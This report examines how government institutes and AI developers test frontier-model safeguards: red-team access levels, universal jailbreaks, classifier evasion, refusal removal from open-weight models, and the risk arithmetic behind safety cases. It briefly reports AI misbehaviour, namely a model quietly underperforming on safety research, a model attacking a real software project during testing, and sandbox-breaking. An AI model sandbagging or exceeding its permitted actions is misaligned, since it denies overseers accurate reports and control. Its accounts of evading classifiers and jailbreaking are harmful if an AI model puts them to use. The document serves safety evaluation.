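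Testers may also receive information that attackers would not have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests giving the red team full knowledge of the protections, or loosening the protections, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who designed the protections, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. Giving testers extra information is a sensible way to use their limited time, but nobody knows how many hours of work it saves them, so it is hard to convert their results into the time an outsider would need.

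### UK AISI's tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of safeguard testing by UK AISI and CAISI. The detailed findings come from these accounts. AISI welcomed the publications in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and confirmed that both companies had provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

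OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes work that began in May of that year. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT agent, a product that can use a computer on the customer's behalf. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
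- helpful-only variants with certain guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of its safety monitors, which are themselves AI models;
- configurations with selected protections switched off.

A monitor's chain of thought can show testers why it blocked one message and allowed another. Testers who know the internal policy can grade an answer against the rule that applies to it.

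AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built custom configurations in response to AISI's findings. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its engineering, others to correct its policy enforcement, and others to train its classifiers further.

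Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed ways for harmful material to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A tester who studied only the model and the classifier would probably have missed these, because both could work perfectly while the product failed to send some traffic through the classifier.

OpenAI reports that AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. Toward the end of testing, universal attacks on the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off a large number of moderation flags. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably detect anyone else who tried this, and that the person would eventually lose their account.

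That inference is plausible, but AISI did not test it directly, because OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working. A real attacker might spread the work over many accounts. The separate ban test that Clymer and colleagues propose would measure how hard this is for an attacker and how much protection bans add.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent

CAISI tested ChatGPT agent for a different kind of failure, in which an outsider attacks the user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the version OpenAI released.

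CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

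A reviewer who looked at each flaw separately could have classed both as harmless. The danger came from how ordinary software, the model and the user's logged-in accounts worked together, so CAISI needed the real product to demonstrate it. A helpful-only model would have added little, because the attack did not depend on persuading the model to answer a forbidden question.

### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

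Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the configurations ranged from unprotected models to models with every safeguard active. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Anthropic says it also supplied helpful-only variants because they allowed precise scoring of harmful outputs and gave a benchmark for capability.

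The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. These scores can show whether a small change brought a failed attempt closer to success, and this makes searching for a weakness much more efficient. An ordinary user would see only that the attempt was blocked, which is one reason they would probably need longer to find the same weakness.

The institutes tested the classifiers before and after Anthropic deployed them, and both times found ways to disguise harmful content and make the classifiers misinterpret their input. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open. The institutes also built an automated system that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

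Anthropic's account does not include the number of weaknesses found or how long each one took to find. It is good evidence that the testing improved the classifiers, but it is not enough to judge how strong they had become.

### The 40-fold difference in expert effort

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for two leading systems released six months apart. The jailbreak had to make the system comply with biological misuse requests. The expert needed about 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than 7 hours to develop a new attack on the later one. That is about 40 times as long, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert did.

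AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These attacks reliably extracted prohibited information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The two findings are compatible because defeating safeguards can take much more effort and still be possible.

The 40-fold figure compares two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not measure progress across the industry. AISI found much less improvement elsewhere. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The same model could be much easier to attack on subjects other than biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. AISI also cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

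More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with results from a public competition to attack AI agents, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 in 2026 had a similar outcome in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that expert red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including when the model acted as an agent over several turns. Digital Today put the time required at about six hours, close to the seven hours for the stronger biological safeguards in the earlier comparison. This is weak evidence that cyber protections were catching up,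 because there are only two times and they come from different systems and requests.

### Astra's results with and without the outer safeguards

OpenAI published many safeguard results for Astra, from several configurations. Each row of the table below measures something different, so the percentages can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Test | Protections active | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
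|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cyber jailbreaks refused | Refusal training only | 91.5% | 59.0% |
| Fixed severe-biology jailbreaks refused | Refusal training only | 98.2% | 10.3% |
| BioTIER: harmful requests refused | Safeguarded configuration | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| BioTIER: benign requests allowed | Safeguarded configuration | 95.3% | 99% |
| Hidden instructions that succeed within 15 attempts (lower is better) | Safeguards-enabled checkpoint for Astra | 8.5% | 27.0% |
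| Search by four private red teams | Safeguards on, with feedback on blocks | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria | Not given |

The jailbreak scores in the first two rows come from the model alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol's are low partly because the prompts targeted earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety in another OpenAI test, which used severe biological requests from sources such as production traffic and red-teaming. OpenAI took half the jailbreak prompts for Astra from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise the attackers used in its training.

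Because a fixed set of prompts does not change when the model refuses, OpenAI also used automated attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every attempt allowed by the attacker's budget. This is stricter than the average refusal rate and closer to the problem a defender faces, since one success may be all an attacker needs. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, but the test still covered only the model, not the full system.

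SecureBio tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra with BioTIER, a set of biological requests, some of which a system should refuse and others it should answer. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful ones. This was a smaller share than the model alone refused in the jailbreak test, probably because the two sets contain different requests and SecureBio wanted refusals in some cases that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio also noted that non-refusals can vary substantially in risk, so the remaining 17.1% should not all be counted as dangerous answers.

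In the BioTIER results, Astra's stronger protection also blocked more benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers need to measure how often a system blocks benign requests as well as harmful ones, because a system that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests. OpenAI warns that some of the higher jailbreak scores for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well.

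In its own red-teaming of the complete system, OpenAI tried old attacks and searched for new ones. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. In one measured part of this work, running Astra alone took the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. The attackers were automated and could see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal policies, so this figure cannot be compared with AISI's hours of expert effort.

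The four private teams also had more information than ordinary users, including which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI rated jailbreaks first by how much prohibited behaviour they unlocked, then by how much of the model's ability they preserved. None of the teams found one that met the criteria. This is better evidence about the public system than the refusal scores, because the classifiers were active and the attackers could adapt. But minor jailbreaks may have worked without meeting the criteria.

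### Different products, different safeguards

A test of the full system usually covers only one way of reaching the model. OpenAI does not apply Astra's misalignment monitor, which looks for unauthorised actions by the model, to one of its developer interfaces because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Another interface accepts some requests that carry no record of the earlier conversation. The monitor can send an alert about these requests, but it cannot connect them into a full sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A tester who saw the monitor stop an attack in ChatGPT therefore could not assume that it would do so on every interface.

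*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI technical report, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model, and publish how often safeguards block harmless requests. The report finds that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the model and leave out some other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. No agreed standard exists for judging whether the safeguards are effective as a whole.

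### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 60 independent attempts to get past a system's safeguards, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

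The success rate could therefore still be as high as about 5% per attempt, the same limit as for 60 runs without sabotage. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately.

Safeguards that fail 5% of the time would offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. With a 4.9% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 60. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%.

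The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of what attackers will do. If the testers tried 60 wordings of one idea, they learned a lot about that idea but almost nothing about others. For a universal jailbreak, it might be better to count whole searches by skilled teams. Four teams failed to find a qualifying jailbreak for Astra. Even if they had worked independently, the same formula would give an upper bound of 53% on the chance that another comparable team would succeed. Their searches involved far more work than four prompts, but many more than four groups of attackers will try once the public has access.

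The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning from their failures. After a hundred blocked attempts, a skilled attacker may know enough to succeed on the next one. Replaying old attacks is therefore weaker evidence than searching for new ones. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had in July 2026 would have prevented its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI means that the safeguards would have blocked the recorded actions, the testing doesn't show what the agents would have tried next.

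The safeguards also change. A new classifier may close one gap and open another, so testers need to repeat old attacks and look for new ones after each important change. Some changes will deliberately loosen the protections. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them to reduce those interruptions. It has also built new products on the model, including always-on agents called dots, which it added to Astra's system card on 29 September, 26 days after the model's release. Attack results from the launch version would not automatically apply to those agents or to the adjusted safeguards.

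## Combining results from different versions

A helpful-only model shows how much a model could do for an attacker, and a test of the full system shows how much of that help an attacker can currently get. The risk depends on both. The chance that one attempt at misuse succeeds is

*v* × *s*

where *v* is the success rate with a helpful-only model and *s* is the share of that success that gets past the safeguards. The table uses invented numbers for two models.

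| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *v*: success rate with the helpful-only version | 40% | 1% |
| *s*: share that gets past the safeguards | 1.4% | 56% |
| *v* × *s*: success rate on the full system | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| After a new jailbreak raises *s* to 70% | 28% | 0.7% |
| After a thief takes the weights and *s* becomes 100% | 40% | 1% |
| After better tools raise *v* to 40% | 0.56% | 22.4% |

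Testers who attacked only the full systems would see about one success in 180 attempts on each, so they could not tell the two models apart. A single new jailbreak would make attacks on model A succeed 50 times as often but barely change the success rate for model B. A helpful-only test would reveal this difference, but on its own it would make A look 40 times as dangerous as B, even though an attacker would currently succeed equally often with either. B would also be less safe than its score suggests if people built better tools around it, because its safeguards stop fewer than half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

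The safeguards' share can change greatly even when the model stays the same. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based group, put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models, The National reported in October 2026. The models gave usable answers just under 2% of the time when users said they were terrorists and 16.9% of the time when users said they were safety researchers.

Testers can multiply *v* by *s* only if both numbers come from the same tasks, with the same tools and time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and let through 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, but multiplying these numbers does not give an attacker's success rate, because the prompts were not ExploitBench tasks. Both numbers are also averages, and an attacker can choose the task where the safeguards are weakest.

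### How much ability survives a jailbreak

The share *s* depends on whether the system answers and on how good the answer is. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured these separately. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of a model's original accuracy that it loses when it answers under a jailbreak, so:

*s* = share of requests answered × (1 − jailbreak tax)

If a jailbreak gets answers to 80% of requests but halves the model's accuracy on them, *s* is 40%.

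The tax is hard to measure on real weapons questions because only experts can grade the answers and outsiders rarely have an unrestricted model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues therefore used system prompts or fine-tuning to make models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects.

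"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of attack and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt. Fine-tuning away the refusals reduced accuracy very little, as did filling the prompt with examples of a model complying. An attack's success at getting answers did not reliably predict their quality. The loss did not shrink with model size or grow with problem difficulty.

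In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

The choice of attacks may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. Decoding skill would not help much against the rewriting attacks that did the most damage in the earlier experiments. Nikolić and colleagues also tested older models, so both findings may be correct for the models and attacks each study tested.

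Jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recall. Across the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary trial of longer biology research tasks, using a helpful-only Opus 4.6 that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The cipher attacks in this trial were imperfect because the model repeatedly reverted to plain text, which a real monitor could read. A more skilled attacker might also lose less of the model's performance.

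The most worrying result concerns Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for a prefix that gets harmful requests past a classifier. On three Claude models, it evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier for 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by less than 5%. Multiplying the figures least favorable to the attacker, 92% evasion and 95% retained accuracy, would put *s* at about 87%.

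That is probably too high an estimate for the full system. The evasion rate counts only blocks by the classifier, so prompts that the model itself refused apparently still count as evasions. Account enforcement might also interrupt the search for a working string. Still, the result makes the jump from 1.4% to 70% in the table seem more plausible. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume that jailbreaks will make a model less capable, which seems right given how little the best attack reduced capability.

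### When a jailbroken model can replace a helpful-only one

An institute without a helpful-only model may have to jailbreak the production model and use the result as an estimate of *v*. The testers can treat a failure as evidence of inability only if the jailbreak gets the model to answer nearly every task and reduces its accuracy by almost nothing.

Even a small performance loss matters near a threshold. If a model's true score is 64% and the threshold is 60%, a relative loss of 7.7% lowers the observed score to 59%, so the model appears to fall below the threshold.

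Testers can use harmless tasks to estimate how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) used a jailbreak to measure what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do on chemical weapons tasks without safeguards, because the researchers had no version without them. To check the jailbreak's effect, they tested the model on harmless tasks with the jailbreak prompt and with a very similar prompt that left out the jailbreak's story. The average score was 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without it, so the jailbreak did not appear to reduce the model's ability.

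This is a good check for that model and that prompt, but it would not detect a model that underperformed only on harmful tasks. OpenAI found a related problem in Astra, which underperformed on safety research without openly refusing. Testers could determine whether the jailbroken model was performing at its full capability only by comparing it on the sensitive tasks with a helpful-only model or one they had fine-tuned.

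When the production model rarely refuses, testers need neither a jailbreak nor a helpful-only version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) used the production version of OpenAI's o3 for cyber comparisons because it refused only 0.7% of the time. For biology, the paper used a helpful-only o3 to represent the most that an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This amounts to setting *s* at 100%. It overstates the risk from a well-protected system, so it is a safe assumption for a developer trying to show that the risk is low.

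### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes a case based on inability, for which a low *v* is enough, from one based on mitigations, which needs evidence about both *v* and *s*.

The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe has to make a case based on mitigations. Their method treats safeguards as a delay rather than a percentage. Experts use capability tests of the helpful-only model to estimate an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time, and the number of requests the attacker would make per day, *Q*. The red team's results provide *E*(*r*), the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. The two fit together as follows:

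p_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_helpful-only(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a plan takes 100 requests and the attacker makes five a day. With the helpful-only model, the plan takes 20 days. If getting all 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker is as likely to have succeeded after 60 days as after 20 days without safeguards, though many attackers may have given up by day 60.

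The developer uses these chances of success to estimate the harm that the model adds, so an error in the capability test carries into that estimate. If poor elicitation makes the helpful-only model look half as useful as it is, the estimate of added harm will be too low by at least half, however thorough the red team was. Errors in the red team's times can distort the estimate similarly, making it too high if the testers were better than real attackers and too low if they were worse.

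Clymer and colleagues simulated the release of a universal jailbreak, using illustrative numbers. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, so the developer's one-month deadline for responding was short enough. The risk rose slowly because the simulated attackers needed a long time to carry out their plans. A month would be too long if an attacker could cause great harm within a few days, but the researchers leave such fast threats to future work.

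### Assumptions that no single version can test

Parts of the argument depend on how one configuration relates to another, or on what people do after release. The first two columns of the table draw on the assumptions that Clymer and colleagues list. The third is an inference about what evidence would help.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They redesign their plan around what the system allows | Red-teamers attempting a whole plan by any route |
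| If the safeguards fail, the model behaves like the helpful-only version | The jailbreak reduces its ability, or the two versions have different skills | The same tasks on both versions, with and without the jailbreak |
| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | The developer loosens a setting or adds a less protected product | Matched tests and records of later changes |
| The model behaves in tests as it will in use | It recognises the test or behaves differently with real users | Comparisons with monitored real use |
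| A public jailbreak does not change the rate of attempts | News of it attracts more attackers | Records of attempted misuse after release |
| Nobody removes the safeguards | Someone steals the weights | A separate assessment of the developer's security |

Clymer and colleagues concede that some assumptions in their model of risk are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. For example, a developer can set the number of requests an attacker needs at the high end of expert estimates. It is harder to choose a cautious figure for the effect of a public jailbreak on the number of attackers, because there may be little past experience to draw on.

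The order and combination of requests can also change the result. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. Suppose a plan has five steps and an attacker gets past the safeguards 30% of the time at each. If the steps are independent, the attacker gets past all five only 0.24% of the time. But if one jailbreak either works on every step or fails on every step, the attacker gets past all five 30% of the time. A test of isolated requests would produce the same score in both cases.

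### Testing a trusted-access tier as its own product

Vetted customers use a trusted-access tier for real work, even if it began as a modified version of a public product. Its developer therefore needs to show that the tier is safe to give to those customers, whatever tests of the public version found.

If a restricted tier has the same weights as the public product, one helpful-only test can cover both, but each version's safeguards need a separate test. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one model with different protections, and their successors appear to be arranged the same way. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and is restricted to organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A strong result for Fable 5.1's classifiers would reveal little about Mythos 5.1 wherever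 Anthropic had relaxed them.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, expanded in August 2026, has two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described Daybreak Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. Daybreak Red offers purpose-trained models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. The difference between the tiers is very large. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026), OpenAI measured how often each completed a set of advanced cyber requests:

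| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Removing the outer guardrails barely changed the result for Sol, so its refusal training was probably enough to stop most of these requests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that Sol can still refuse some dual-use requests through Blue. With Astra, however, Blue access unlocked nearly all of OpenAI's exploit-demonstration tasks. A tier's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it unlocks for a particular model and task.

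GPT-5.6-Cyber also needs its own capability test. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the company made the model refuse less than Sol and also trained it to be better at specialised tasks, such as finding unknown flaws and combining exploits. Testing a helpful-only Sol could show what Sol would do without refusals, but not what this further training added. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High but below Critical, and said when it announced the model that a fuller system card would follow. Until then, outsiders had less evidence about a product that certain customers could already use.

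The same issue arose in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched with its own system card. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reported OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If that is correct, even a helpful-only test of Astra would have understated what Daybreak Red customers could do with GPT-6 Cyber.

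Daybreak Red is meant to give legitimate users some of the help that the public product should keep from attackers, so much of the risk comes from a stolen account, a false identity or a dishonest employee at an approved company. OpenAI uses identity checks and legal attestations, and said it would require hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. A red team would test these controls by trying to obtain or take over an account, because a jailbreak test would not cover them.

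Unauthorised actions by the model itself also matter more in these tiers, because an approved user may give a highly capable model difficult security work with fewer blocks in place. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added monitoring for misalignment and more frequent check-ins when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Testers should run propensity tests with these protections set up as customers will have them, and again without them to see what the protections prevent.

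The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

### Open-weight models without refusals

If a model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, a determined user can get around all its safeguards, so *s* is close to 100%. Further training can also raise *v*, so even the developer's helpful-only version may not show how high *v* can go.

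Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI dealt with both problems before the company released its gpt-oss models in 2025. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it for biology or cybersecurity, assuming an attacker would have technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

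On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. It did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser.

The original model had never refused the cybersecurity test questions, so there were no refusals to remove. Specialised training produced little improvement, and neither the modified model nor o3 could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

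The modified gpt-oss scored below the helpful-only o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so the comparison supported releasing gpt-oss. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on gpt-oss being less capable than a model below the threshold. It would not justify releasing an open-weight model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity.

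The researchers acknowledge that the study may also have missed some ability. They had limited training data and simple tools, and an attacker could restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Removing such knowledge is one of the few protections that could still work after refusals are removed, because it is meant to lower *v* itself. OpenAI had cut several biology-related data sets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, but this modest cut had no clear benefit. When the researchers removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, the two models performed similarly in biology.

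By 2026, removing refusals from many open-weight models required little expertise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article from May, reported that journalists had used a tool called Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Heretic uses "abliteration", which alters a model's weights to suppress refusals. Heretic's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

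The journalists' tests show that refusals were easy to remove, but they do not show how useful the answers would have been to an attacker. Google said it runs rigorous internal safety evaluations before releasing open models. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any version it considers a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Such a capability assessment would need to cover a version without refusals to be informative.

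Tech Against Terrorism's survey included 13 models with their safeguards removed, and all 13 failed. However, all but two of the 134 models surveyed gave at least some useful help, so a pass or fail result does not show how much difference removing the safeguards made. The group wants developers to test how hard a model's safeguards are to remove before releasing it, and to publish the results. Such tests would expose weak protections, but one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. Developers would learn more about the eventual risk by removing the safeguards themselves and measuring what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

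According to the Financial Times article, open models have historically narrowed the gap with leading closed models within six to 12 months. If that continues, an institute's helpful-only tests of a closed model also give a rough early warning of what anyone may be able to run on their own hardware within about a year.

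## Which versions the US and UK institutes have received

UK AISI and CAISI have received helpful-only models, production models with their classifiers off, and complete products. Some published accounts of these tests list the protections that were active, while others give little more than the model's name and the fact that an institute tested it.

UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April, it announced an agreement with CAISI's predecessor to test models jointly and share research and model access. The two institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

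Most information about some of the newest tests comes from the press. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The following month, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) listed UK AISI among the organisations that had tested Anthropic's new model before release.

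The table gives the date of each test where possible, and otherwise the date of publication. "Pre-release" describes the timing, not which protections were active. "Not stated" means the press account of the test gives no details.

| Date | Model | Institute | Configuration | Question tested | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both | Pre-release | Joint pre-deployment evaluation | By the institutes |
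| December 2024 | o1 | Both | Pre-release | Joint pre-deployment evaluation | By the institutes |
| 2025 | Models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | From no protections to all of them; helpful-only variants | Safeguards | By Anthropic, without counts or times |
| May to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | Helpful-only variants; selected protections off; complete product | Safeguards against biological misuse | By OpenAI, in summary |
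| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | Attacks on the agent's users | By OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot | Sabotage of safety research | By AISI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot in the sabotage tests | Sabotage; cyber capability | By AISI |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Safeguards on in the jailbreak tests | Cyber capability; safeguards | By AISI |
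| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards off | Cyber capability | In part, chiefly on unauthorised actions |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Pre-release; cyber classifiers off in the attack simulations | Unauthorised attacks; sabotage | By AISI and OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None received before release | None | None |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | UK AISI | Not stated | Risks and safeguards | Testing under way |
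| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Safeguards off; refusal training unclear | Cyber capability | By AISI |

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the fullest descriptions of access in 2025, when they explained how the institutes had attacked their safeguards. In 2026, most results came from AISI and concerned capability or unauthorised behaviour, often with the classifiers off. The jailbreak tests of GPT-5.5 are an exception. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about what recent models do without their outer protections, but less about how well those protections resist a government red team. The 2025 results are a poor guide to that resistance because both companies have since changed their models and safeguards.

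AISI has also tested protections that customers never see. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. These monitors help justify letting a company's own staff use a dangerous model, and a test of the public product would not cover them.

Even for a well-documented test, the exact configuration can be unclear. After Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project in July 2026, AISI and Anthropic both investigated. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that AISI had disabled the "provider cyber safeguards". According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic instead referred to the safeguards on its general-release models. Neither description makes clear whether the model still had its refusal training. Anthropic's description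 is also slightly odd because Mythos 5 was a restricted model whose approved users already faced fewer safeguards than the public. An outsider would need a list of what AISI had switched off to work out how far the test differed from those users' normal access.

### Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

UK AISI expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards. But as of late October 2026, AISI had not published a blog post evaluating a particular model from Google, xAI, Meta or Microsoft, judging by the posts' titles and summaries. AISI may have included these companies' models in broader comparisons, such as its test of seven language models on two simulated networks. The companies may also report AISI's findings in their own system cards.

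The institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer. In July 2026, they jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its cyber capability trailed that of leading closed US models. Other researchers can in principle repeat such a test on the same weights. They can't repeat a test of a closed model's helpful-only version, so they have to trust the institute and the developer to describe that version accurately.

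### CAISI's agreements

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had already had partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. A spokesperson said the earlier partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding, which are often not legally binding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta is not among the five companies.

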